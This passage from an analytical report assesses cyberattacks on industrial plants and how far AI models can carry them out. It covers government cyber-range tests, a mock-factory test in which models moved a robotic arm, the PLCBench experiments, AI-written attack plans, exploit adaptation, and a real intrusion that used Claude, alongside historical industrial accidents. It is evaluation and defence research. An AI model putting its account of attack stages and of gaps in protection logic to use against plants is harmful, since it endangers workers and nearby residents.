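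The food plant is the best of the three examples, and it suggests that the barrier to breaking machinery is sometimes fairly low. The attacker who destroyed its compressors had to understand refrigeration, but any refrigeration engineer knows that liquid ruins a compressor. fast16 never touched any machinery, so it shows how much sabotage developers can know but not what it takes to break a plant. Help Net Security goes too far in attributing the whole difference between the destroyed compressors and ZionSiphon to knowledge of the machinery. ZionSiphon deleted itself because of an ordinary programming mistake, and with more time its developers might have learned what they didn't know about the machinery.

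### Poland, the United States and Britain

On 29 December 2025, during snow and freezing weather, attackers struck energy sites across Poland, including at least 30 wind and solar farms. CERT Polska, one of the country's national cyber response teams, writes in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that the attackers damaged the devices linking the farms to local grid operators. The operators could no longer control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. In two cases the attackers also disabled protective relays. A disabled relay does harm only if an electrical fault occurs, and CERT Polska mentions no attempt to cause one.

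The attackers also tried to erase data at a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software on the plant's computers blocked the attempt. Intruders, probably the same attackers, had been in the plant's network on and off since March and had taken a particular interest in the control systems.

The attackers caused more disruption at a second, smaller heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* says they spent about a week exploring its network and then stopped several controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the process. The operators reloaded the controllers' programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

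CERT Polska compares the whole campaign to arson, so these attackers wanted to destroy things. They broke electronics and tried to erase data, but CERT Polska reports no damage to a turbine or any other heavy machine. This fits the idea that a lack of plant knowledge keeps attackers from breaking machinery. Stopping a controller requires little understanding of the process, and engineers generally design turbines to come to rest safely when their controls fail. Making a turbine overspeed requires much more knowledge of the plant. But the attackers might have known how to do worse and chosen not to.

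Accounts differ on how close Poland came to disaster. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, a senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. But CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. The minister's figure is close to the number of people who depend on the large heat plant, where a successful attack could have left homes without heating in midwinter.

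The incidents of July 2026 also mainly interrupted operations. In the United States, hackers hit more than 30 community water utilities, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant* says the attacks affected more than a dozen states and investigators believe Iran-backed groups were responsible. The intruders changed passwords and network addresses on controllers. Several utilities could no longer see what their equipment was doing, and some equipment shut down. Insider.gr's *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στη Βρετανία*, a Greek article drawing on the *Telegraph*, adds that the attacks caused flooding and a loss of tap pressure, and that some authorities advised people to boil their water. Neither article mentions deaths or wrecked machinery.

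The water attacks caused inconvenience and some risk to health, but required little knowledge of waterworks. An attacker who locks the operators out does not need to know which pump matters most. This kind of attack can spread widely, but its effects are hard to predict and usually end when staff regain control.

In the same month, suspected Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, called it a "small-scale energy generator" and did not name it. Infostart's *Iráni hackerek napokra leállítottak egy brit erőművet* (2026), a Hungarian report, identifies it as a gas-fired plant of a kind that starts up when demand rises suddenly. Britain has about 300 of these, typically with a capacity of around 15 megawatts. The outage had no noticeable effect on the electricity supply, and officials have reported no damage to the plant. They have not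 explained how the attackers got in or why the repair took four days.

### Other reasons for the small toll

Attackers may lack a reason to destroy machinery as well as knowledge of the plant. Criminals, for instance, have little to gain from wrecking it. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research company Forrester, says in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that ransomware gangs want money and that hurting people is bad for business. This motive is enough to explain most of the 57 attacks, whatever the attackers' skill. It also explains the fall in attacks since 2024, which was largely a fall in ransomware. Ginter and colleagues attribute that fall partly to gangs that now steal data without locking computers, and partly to the closure of a major ransomware provider. They expect the numbers to rise again in 2026 and 2027.

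States sometimes want to do damage, but TechTarget suggests that even government hackers probably hold back because the victim could respond in kind. This is plausible for Russia in Poland, a NATO member, but less convincing for Iran in 2026. The United States and Israel had already attacked Iran, so the threat of retaliation was weaker, and hackers linked to Iran did target water, power and food. Apart from the Israeli compressors, they mostly achieved short outages. *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes such operations as unlikely to change the course of the war.

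Business Today's *Landmark hit* reports another possible motive for the British attack. Experts said the hackers mainly wanted to prove that they could get in, which would not require destroying anything.

States may also be saving their best methods. Ginter and colleagues point out that an expensive hacking tool loses value once defenders have seen it, so a government team will use the cheapest one that works. The public record would then understate what states can do. This claim is hard to test because, if it is true, the evidence will be missing, but it is a good reason not to treat past attacks as an upper limit. To the extent that fear of retaliation explains the small toll, the toll is also a poor guide to what an attacker without that fear would do.

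Some attacks also go unreported. Companies that tell regulators about an attack usually do so in confidence, and their lawyers often advise them to publish as little as possible. Governments at war may order victims to deny the attack. Ginter and colleagues accept that their count is too low, but doubt that many serious cases are missing, because blackouts and explosions are hard to hide.

They also cite a survey by the training organisation SANS, in which about 10 of 330 respondents reported a security incident that had degraded or stopped an engineering system in the previous year. They call this a small number, but it is 3 percent of the sample. The same rate among 10,000 industrial companies would mean 300 incidents a year, several times their worldwide count. This comparison is rough, because the respondents were not a random sample and the survey included incidents caused by employees'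 mistakes, but it suggests that the public record misses many minor disruptions.

Victims may mistake as many attacks for accidents as they keep secret. The owner of the smaller Polish heat plant first assumed that maintenance contractors had caused the shutdown. CERT Polska suspected otherwise only because it knew about the other attacks that day, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Meanwhile, Ginter and colleagues had classed the Polish campaign as a near miss because the power stayed on, and left it out of their count of 57 for 2025. The turbine shutdown appears to meet their criteria, so the count should probably be at least 58.

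The British plant was too small to be legally required to report a cyberattack, according to a government source quoted by Business Today. And fast16 went unexplained for about two decades. Companies could easily mistake slow or subtle sabotage for bad luck, as Iran apparently did at Natanz. Sudden mass casualties, by contrast, bring in outside investigators, although those investigators do not always look for a hacker. Under-reporting is therefore a good reason to distrust the number 57, but a much weaker reason to think that cyberattacks have secretly caused a catastrophe.

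Safeguards are also part of the reason few attackers have broken machinery. In Poland, security software saved the data at the large heat plant, and operators used backups to restart the smaller one. In Israel, staff noticed the altered limits on one refrigeration system. The Norwegian river had plenty of room for the extra water. No published account of these incidents mentions a relief valve or mechanical trip stopping the damage. Such a device may have acted unreported, but most of the attacks never pushed a process far enough to need one.

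Lack of motive therefore explains why most attacks did not break machinery, and lack of plant knowledge is a good explanation for many of the rest. Lack of knowledge is hard to distinguish from restraint, because an attacker who cannot destroy a turbine leaves much the same evidence as one who chooses not to. The attacker who broke the compressors at the Israeli food plant had both the knowledge and the will to do so.

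### Groups that study control loops

The knowledge barrier may be getting lower. The industrial cybersecurity company Dragos found that several hacking groups on different sides of international politics are now mapping control loops. A control loop is the sensor, controller and valve or motor that together keep one part of a process steady, such as the pressure in the heated vessel. According to the Dragos report quoted by TechTarget, the groups break into the computers that engineers use to program controllers, and copy configuration files and alarm data. Dragos believes this removes the "last practical barrier" to physical harm for an attacker who already has access.

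Dragos, Kaspersky and Waterfall Security sell protection against these groups, so they benefit when customers are worried. Waterfall's threat report recommends the kind of gateway that the company makes. Such reports often lean towards alarm. Ginter's *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025* describes the 57 attacks as having "caused real-world damage", although most caused delays. In *number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, Peterson (2026) objects to the threat report's claim that attacks by states and activists doubled. They rose from seven to 14, which he considers too few for percentages to mean much, and attacks by states alone fell from six to three. But he praises Waterfall for opening with the overall decline and for publishing every case so that others can check it.

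Evidence from public agencies supports Dragos's basic finding. CERT Polska saw intruders look specifically for control systems at the large heat plant. US agencies have warned that a group they believe is linked to Iran has been breaking into controllers at water, energy and government sites since at least March 2026. The group falsified the data on operators' screens and copied the controllers' project files. These files contain much of the information an outsider lacks, such as which signals a controller reads and how it responds.

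Dragos's phrase about the last barrier is still an overstatement, because a stolen control program may show which valve a controller moves and at what pressure it responds, but not whether the relief valve behind it is big enough. The group also has to get its plan right without rehearsing it, unless it can build a copy of the plant or a good simulation.

General engineering knowledge is probably the easiest part to obtain. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told TechTarget that anyone determined enough can now use AI to absorb publicly available technical drawings and process manuals. Help Net Security reports that an intruder at a Mexican water utility learned of its industrial gateway from an AI model.

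## What AI models have done against industrial control systems

In November 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, Cary and Cebul predicted that machine learning would make "the good attackers better" at industrial attacks without helping the less skilled. They had in mind models that attackers would train on a plant's data historian, a database of past sensor readings and commands that plants often keep. An attacker who stole this database could build an imitation of the plant and rehearse the attack on it, which might prevent mistakes like the one that exposed Triton.

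Researchers have used a machine learning model to find attacks on a small water treatment system built for experiments. They trained the model on the system's logged operating data, and a second program then searched for settings that would make a tank overflow. It found 27 attacks in simulation, and such attacks also worked on the real system in further tests. Mechanical protection might have stopped them, but the system had none.

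The forecast was reasonable for that kind of technology, because only someone who could already break into a plant, copy the historian and write code for unusual equipment could have used it. The general-purpose models of 2026 can do much of the breaking in and coding themselves, and several organisations have tested how much of an attack the models can carry out. Each test covers only some of the steps an attacker has to complete.

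### Reaching the control network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their hacking skill on simulated networks called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is a company network that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours to take over. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes this attack as having seven steps.

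In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over the company network in three of ten attempts but could not complete the Cooling Tower test. It got stuck on ordinary IT systems before reaching the industrial ones, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later failed at the same stage.

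In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but no later Cooling Tower results appear to be public.

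Both ranges were easier than a real company's network. The models started with access to the network, nobody defended it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences, so a model could keep trying after a failure. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but at a real plant the first failure might alert the staff.

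AISI's two reports also don't mention a safety instrumented system (SIS) or any mechanical protection in Cooling Tower. Completing the range therefore shows that a model can get through a simulated office network and attack the control system behind it, but not that it could have caused an accident there.

AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with strong security settings and no planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

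Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports results AISI published in December. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, gained administrator control of the research computers in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's figure of just over five hours is probably for a single fast run.

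AISI listed many caveats. The range had automatic security software but no security team, and one standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models skip a stage by reaching protected computers without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. Other conditions probably held the models back. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human helper could improve them.

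The missing security team may be the most important caveat. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI security testing company Irregular, found that the model succeeded in all the simulated network attacks but only 52 percent of the evasion challenges. It was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but not noticeably better at avoiding detection. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with Zero Energy. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", or AISI may have given the model more time.

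Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but that the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own. This matters to industry because attackers commonly reach plants through the office network. However, Zero Energy had no plant behind its office network, so the models never had to cross from one to the other. A unidirectional gateway between the two would have prevented even a highly capable model from sending commands through it to the plant.

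### Moving equipment

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US contractor that sells cybersecurity services, connected AI models to real machinery. It built a mock factory in an isolated laboratory in Virginia, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, several programmable logic controllers (PLCs), a motor and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the models achieved all eight attack goals the company set. The testers told the models which parts of the network to work in but gave them no engineering documents.

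In one run, a model found the robotic arm, took administrator control of it and moved it. In another, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. By comparison, the attackers at the smaller Polish heat and power plant explored the network for about a week before they stopped its controllers, though they may not have been in a hurry.

The models could also recover from mistakes. One changed the wrong version of an operator screen, noticed that nothing had happened in the control room and then found the right version. It also discovered a gateway with trusted connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified, and concluded that it could send commands to the PLCs and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. In the heated vessel example, this would start the accident and remove the operators' response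 to the alarm. But Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, points out that the model only inferred that it could do both at once, and that the test did not show it deceiving an operator about a real process.

InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek article, reports that the models needed human approval before using any exploit or taking any action with a physical effect. The testers could have helped the models only by rejecting steps that might have made an attack fail, and the published accounts do not say how often they rejected anything. The results are therefore good evidence that the models could work out the steps, but weaker evidence that they could complete an attack unsupervised.

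Firewalls and the separation between networks slowed the models down, and one controller at first rejected a command to stop. In one test, a local control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. If that setting was a physical switch, nobody could have changed it over a network, as with the key at Petro Rabigh. The models often got past other obstacles by trying a different method or route.

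The model mapped the arm's protection zones and limits of movement, then made a controlled movement that did no damage. None of the accounts mentions an independent SIS, a relief valve, or a process that could have released enough energy to hurt many people. Booz Allen chose the objectives itself and has not named the two models it used, so other researchers cannot repeat the test exactly.

### Holding a process in a harmful state

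An attacker's single command often achieves little, because the controller corrects the process a moment later. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could overcome that correction. They connected four commercial programmable logic controllers (PLCs), one at a time, to computer simulations of four processes. The PLCs ran real control programs, but the tanks and heaters were simulated.

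The models started with network access to the PLC, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank more than 85 percent full for 30 seconds. They had to find out by experiment, within an hour and 100 actions, how to communicate with the PLC and which of its stored values affected the process. Five models each attempted every combination of four PLCs and four processes three times, for a total of 240 runs.

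| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 |
| Changed a value in the PLC | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Kept the process outside its normal range for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The models succeeded in 31 percent of runs overall. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models succeeded in between 5 and 15 each. GPT-5.5 was also the only model to succeed at least once with every combination, but it succeeded all three times with only nine of the 16, an inconsistency that would matter to an attacker who gets only one chance.

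Most failures happened at one of two points. The first was communication with the PLC, where 98 runs ended. The models had almost no trouble with two of the PLCs, but on each of the other two, only 12 of 60 runs read any data. When Zhou and colleagues replaced all four with a software controller that used a common protocol, every run got as far as changing a value that the process uses. Unfamiliar equipment therefore protected the simulated plant quite well against the weaker models, but much less well against GPT-5.5. Zhou and colleagues do not expect this protection to last.

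The second point was control of the process. Another 62 runs changed a relevant value but did not hold the harmful state. Holding it was harder when the process was more complicated. Of the runs that changed a relevant value, 25 of 34 succeeded with a single tank, but only 11 of 33 did with four connected tanks, where the goal was to overfill one while keeping another about half full.

In a separate comparison on the two easier PLCs, Zhou and colleagues gave the models more information about the process by showing them extra measurements and the state of the control loop. Among runs that had changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44 to 64 percent. This fits the view that a lack of plant knowledge is a barrier, but it also suggests that a model can acquire some of that knowledge during an attack by changing something and watching what happens.

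A real plant would usually make such experiments harder. The single simulated tank goes from half full to 85 percent in about eight seconds if its inlet is open and its drain is shut. Large industrial tanks fill much more slowly, so a model would wait longer for the result of each guess, and staff, who were absent from the experiment, would have longer to notice. The instructions also stated that the goal was achievable, which a real attacker might not know.

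Other conditions made the task harder than a real attack might be. The models could not change the PLC's program or settings, and the limits of an hour and 100 actions stopped some runs that might have succeeded with more time or actions. The models were also older than those that solved Zero Energy. The newest models would probably succeed more often, but nobody has published a repeat of the test with them.

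### The safeguards missing from the tests

PLCBench included safety limits, but they ran in the same PLC as the ordinary controls, not in a separate SIS. A process could also enter a harmful state before reaching those limits. In the heating process, for example, a run succeeded if the temperature stayed above 130°C, but the automatic shutdown acted only above 135°C. A model could therefore succeed by keeping the temperature between 130°C and 135°C, without defeating the shutdown, and a separate SIS with the same limit would not have acted either.

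If engineers have set the limits properly, a process that stays within them should be safe. Holding a tank at 86 percent might then ruin a batch of product, but it would not burst the tank. PLCBench is good evidence that a model can learn to steer an unfamiliar process, but not that it can get past a protection layer.

One of the four processes is more worrying. Its harmful state was a high liquid level combined with a temperature above 60°C. The safety logic opened the drain when the level was very high, but left the heater as it was. Of the 34 runs that had changed a relevant value, 19 held the combination for 30 seconds. Protection that checks each measurement separately can miss a danger that comes from two moderately high readings together. A simple relay or a relief valve could miss it too.

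None of the published accounts of Cooling Tower, Booz Allen's tests or PLCBench describes an independent SIS or a mechanical safeguard. To illustrate how much this matters for the heated vessel, suppose an intruder has already disabled the alarms and the SIS, and that the success rates in PLCBench are the chances of overpressuring the vessel, although no process in PLCBench involved pressure.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest model | GPT-5.5, the strongest |
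|---|---|---|
| Chance of overpressuring the vessel | 10% | 79% |
| Chance of an accident, no relief valve | 10% | 79% |
| Chance of an accident, relief valve that fails 1 time in 100 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The stronger model poses about eight times the risk with or without the valve, but a suitable valve keeps the risk from either model below 1 percent. Better AI therefore adds the most risk where such a valve is missing, is too small or does not protect against the hazard.

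None of these tests let a model look for a dangerous condition that the plant's safeguards do not cover, like the second reaction at T2 Laboratories. Such a test would be more informative than one that only added a relief valve, which would reveal little if the model just tried to overpressure a vessel that the valve was big enough to protect.

### Writing a plan

The security company Frenos tested whether AI models could plan an industrial attack, but didn't require them to carry it out on real equipment. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos ran 16,980 tests on ten models in October 2026. Of these, 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan, and most of the rest asked for a single decision. The three best models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download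 and run, did so in 36.2 percent.

The 90 percent figure needs qualifying, because Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, a Turkish article that draws on Axios, gives the same three models a full success rate of only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. If both figures describe the same plans, well over half of the plans were workable in outline but flawed. Frenos said that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have.

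How much these errors matter depends on who uses the plan. An experienced attacker could probably spot a missing step and add it, so a flawed plan might still save a lot of work. A novice might not notice until the attack failed. A model acting alone would have to find and correct the error during the attack, as one of Booz Allen's models did with the operator screen. But some errors at a plant cannot be corrected, because they shut the process down or alert the staff.

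Frenos gave the models the information they needed about each target, and acknowledged that the study did not show AI choosing targets or attacking them without human direction. It has not named the models, and the news reports do not include the rules it used to grade the plans. Without those rules, readers can't tell from either percentage how likely a plan would be to work at a real site. It is also unclear from the reports whether a plan had to deal with an SIS or a relief valve.

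### Adapting an exploit to another controller

The attackers in most of these tests used the equipment's normal commands. An exploit, which takes advantage of a software flaw, can sometimes give an intruder more control, but it usually works on only one model of device. The security company Forescout had already written an exploit for one PLC. In an experiment published in 2026, it asked Anthropic's Claude to adapt the exploit to a similar PLC from the same manufacturer.

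Claude succeeded with a lot of help from a researcher, who had to steer it off false leads and explain parts of the PLC's software. It also ran out of working memory in several sessions. The last stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. That figure excludes the earlier stages and the researcher's time. Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI.

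Once the exploit worked, Claude moved much faster, writing two working programs to run on the PLC within 12 minutes. Both were harmless and only sent signals over the network. Forescout then asked it to turn them into a tool for controlling the PLC remotely. One of Claude's attempts overwrote part of the PLC's permanent memory and disabled the device for good.

That mistake could have set an attacker back as much as the one in Triton did. At a hazardous plant, a dead PLC would probably have triggered a safe shutdown, and the attacker would have lost the chance to cause something worse.

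The experiment is weak evidence about the newest models, because Forescout used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are older than Mythos Preview. Newer models may already need less help than these two did. A similar fall in cost would most help someone attacking many sites with different equipment.

Forescout is also one of the few organisations discussed here to have worked on a safety system. In earlier research, it showed how an intruder might use the original exploit to defeat a movable bridge's safety system. This research took substantial expertise and effort from human researchers, and Forescout has not reported an AI model repeating it.

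### AI in real intrusions

A Mexican intruder broke into several government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, and learned of a water utility's industrial gateway from an AI model. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the attack on the utility, which serves the Monterrey area. The intruder used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to analyse the stolen data. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them AI-written malicious scripts.

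The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. After getting into the utility's office network, they asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office to the industrial systems, identified it as important and looked for a way in. It read the manufacturer's documents and tried many passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into the industrial network.

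Cary and Cebul predicted that attackers would still need skill with industrial systems, and this case counts against that part of their forecast. According to Dragos, the intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of these systems, and Claude supplied what they lacked. But Claude helped only with the search for a way in. The attack ended at a login page, long before the intruder needed to know what a valve or pump would do.

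Dragos concludes that current models save attackers time without giving them new industrial capabilities. That is a fair conclusion about this intrusion, in which Claude relied on publicly known techniques. The conclusion is less certain for later models, because AISI saw the two Astra models do original security research, which it had not seen earlier models do. But they did so on an office network, and no published case shows a model inventing a new way to damage a plant.

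Most outsiders who contact industrial controllers over the internet do not try to change anything. Help Net Security cites the network company Cato Networks, which counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from controllers between September and November 2025. All the attempts to write data came from one machine. Most of those scanning the internet may only have been looking for exposed equipment. Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain why so few tried to write data, since 141 of the 142 PLCBench runs that could read from a PLC could also write to it. The PLCs in PLCBench deliberately allowed such changes, but many real controllers are just as open.

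In August 2026, five US federal agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in a joint advisory that hackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens PLCs and disguising the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The targeted sectors included manufacturing, energy, water and chemical processing (NSA, 2026).

The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, says the activity consisted mainly of reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. But the scripts could read and change a PLC's memory and program, which is more than the models in PLCBench could do. TechCentral.ie quotes the agencies' list of possible consequences, which includes safety incidents and equipment damage, but the agencies did not report that any had occurred.

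*NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the advisory also covers Siemens' safety controllers, computers that can run a safety instrumented system (SIS). Their inclusion does not mean that the hackers had broken into one, and disabling an SIS would not by itself cause an accident.

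## How much harm an accident at one site can do

If an attacker gets past a plant's safeguards, the harm depends on what the plant holds and who is nearby. The five accidents described here, none of which involved hackers, show how widely the harm can vary. One wrecked a fuel depot without killing anyone, while another killed thousands of people.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held about 42 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. According to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014), the pressure in the tank rose from 0.14 to 3.8 bar, a rupture disc broke, and a safety valve opened. About 40 tonnes of the chemical escaped and drifted at ground level into the shantytowns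 next to the plant.

The official death toll is 3,787, and other estimates range from 5,000 to 25,000. Even the official figure is about 75 times the catastrophe threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. That figure also meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so an accident at a single site can cause harm on that scale.

The disc and the valve worked, but the equipment meant to treat the escaping gas did not. The valve led to a scrubber, where caustic soda was meant to neutralise the gas, and then to a flare. Staff had not checked the soda for almost six weeks, and the scrubber was too small for such a release. Workers had taken the flare apart for maintenance a few days earlier. The refrigeration that should have kept the chemical at about 0°C had been off for months, and staff had disconnected the high-temperature alarms because they rang constantly without cooling. Union Carbide acknowledged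 in its report, quoted in Bhopal Medical Appeal's *UCC's Report*, that neither the flare nor the refrigeration was working.

How the water got in remains disputed. *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014) describes four theories, including a botched pipe-washing job and sabotage by an employee, which was Union Carbide's explanation. The company argued that no safety system can protect against deliberate malicious acts. Macleod, a chemical engineer, replies that working safety systems would have prevented the disaster or made it much less severe, whatever the cause. This argument is convincing for the refrigeration, which slows the reaction no matter who starts it, but less so for the undersized scrubber. The same reasoning applies to a cyberattack.

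With cold storage and reliable thermometers, operators might have had time to stop the release. People outside the plant had much less chance to protect themselves, because the plant's alarm sounded at 00:30 but the public siren did not start until about 2:30, when the release was ending. Macleod notes that the area had no emergency plan, and that a wet cloth over the nose and mouth might have saved many lives if people had also known to stay indoors or flee across the wind.

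### Two overfilled vessels

Relief valves also opened at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how operators restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for over three hours without letting any out. At one point the control system showed a depth of 2.4 metres when the liquid was 48 metres deep. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and the tower had no automatic shutdown to prevent overfilling.

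The liquid eventually spilled into a pipe that ran 45 metres down from the top of the tower to three relief valves. The weight of liquid in the pipe raised the pressure at the valves from about 1.4 to 4.4 bar, and they opened for six minutes. They discharged into a drum too small to hold the liquid, which then shot out of a tall stack with no flare. The fuel formed a vapour cloud, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited it.

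The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of which stood 37 metres from the drum. The deaths alone are well below the catastrophe threshold, so whether the accident counts as a catastrophe depends on how many injuries were serious and how much of the $1.5 billion in financial losses was physical damage.

An operator could have noticed the problem by comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out, but the control screen did not make the imbalance clear and BP's training did not teach operators to calculate it. Managers could also have cleared the trailers before the restart. BP had a policy meant to keep non-essential staff away during restarts, but the refinery did not follow it effectively.

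Less than nine months later, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards in Britain, traces the accident to two failed devices. At 3:05 on a Sunday morning the tank's gauge stuck, so the screen showed a steady level while the tank kept filling. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because nobody at the depot knew it needed a padlock to hold a lever in the working position.

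Petrol began to overflow at Buncefield at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded about 24 minutes later. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and lasted five days. The accident injured over 40 people but killed nobody. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts the damage at more than $1.6 billion, so the accident passes the $1 billion threshold if most of that was physical destruction.

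The supervisors had two and a half hours to notice the stuck gauge before the tank overflowed. Their screen had an emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it. They could stop the flow from that pipeline only by phoning another terminal or using a manual call point on the neighbouring site. Passers-by and tanker drivers eventually saw the vapour and alerted staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion.

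The regulators concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected such a severe explosion given what was known at the time. An attacker would therefore have found the result hard to predict, as with the second reaction at T2 Laboratories. The regulators also thought that more people might have been hurt if the nearby industrial estate had not been quiet, and an attacker can choose a busier time.

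### A turbine with worn bolts

On 17 August 2009, the cover of a turbine broke loose at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Siberia. Water from behind the dam threw the spinning rotor out of its pit and flooded the turbine hall. The accident killed 75 people, which is above the threshold.

Power Magazine's *Investigating the Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydro Power Plant Disaster*, which draws on the plant's operating logs, reports that fatigue had damaged an average of 65 percent of the cross-section of the bolts holding the turbine down, and that some bolts seem to have had no nuts. The vibration of the turbine's bearing had reached 840 micrometres, compared with a permitted maximum of 160. A new vibration monitor was working, but the plant had not formally accepted it for continuous use, so operators were not allowed to rely on its readings.

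A computer command contributed to this accident. The evening before, a fire cut communications at another power station, so dispatchers transferred its job of balancing the grid to Sayano-Shushenskaya. Automatic controls then adjusted the output of several turbines to match demand. At 8:13 they set the damaged turbine to a power level that engineers advised against because it causes heavy vibration. An intruder in those controls could have sent the same command. But five other turbines were under the same automatic control and none tore loose from its mountings, so the condition of the bolts probably mattered more than the command.

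Some doubt remains about the cause. IAHR (2020), an association of hydraulic engineers, points out that the Russian regulator's finding of metal fatigue was tentative and did not explain the very large upward force on the turbine. The regulator withdrew its report a few months after publishing it.

The station had lost its own power supply, so someone had to manually close the gates that feed the turbines to stop the water. Five men with flashlights had to smash metal doors to reach the controls, and they finished closing the gates at 9:30, more than an hour after the failure. Repair work had also brought over 100 people into a hall where about 12 normally worked. With the usual staff, the same failure would probably have killed far fewer people.

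### Two regulators and one abandoned pipe

A construction job set off the gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, on 13 September 2018. The NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), the official US accident report, explains that a backup failed for the same reason as the device it was backing up.

The local network supplied homes with gas at about 0.03 bar, roughly 1/150 of the pressure in the pipes that fed it. Each pressure-reducing station had two regulators in series, so the second could take over if the first failed. Each regulator measured the pressure through a sensing pipe attached to the gas main. Workers replacing an old iron main cut it off while both sensing pipes from one station were still connected. The pressure in the abandoned main fell, both regulators opened fully to compensate, and high-pressure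 gas flowed into people's homes.

The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, killed one person and sent 22 people to hospital. The accident was therefore below the threshold for deaths and injuries, although it spread across three towns.

A hacker in the company's control centre could not have done this, because the centre could monitor the pressure but not change it. For the same reason, the staff there could not stop it. They called a technician two minutes after the first high-pressure alarm, but nobody shut the faulty regulators for more than 20 minutes, and crews took over three hours to close all the valves. Equipment that nobody can operate remotely is safer from hackers, but someone has to travel to it in an emergency.

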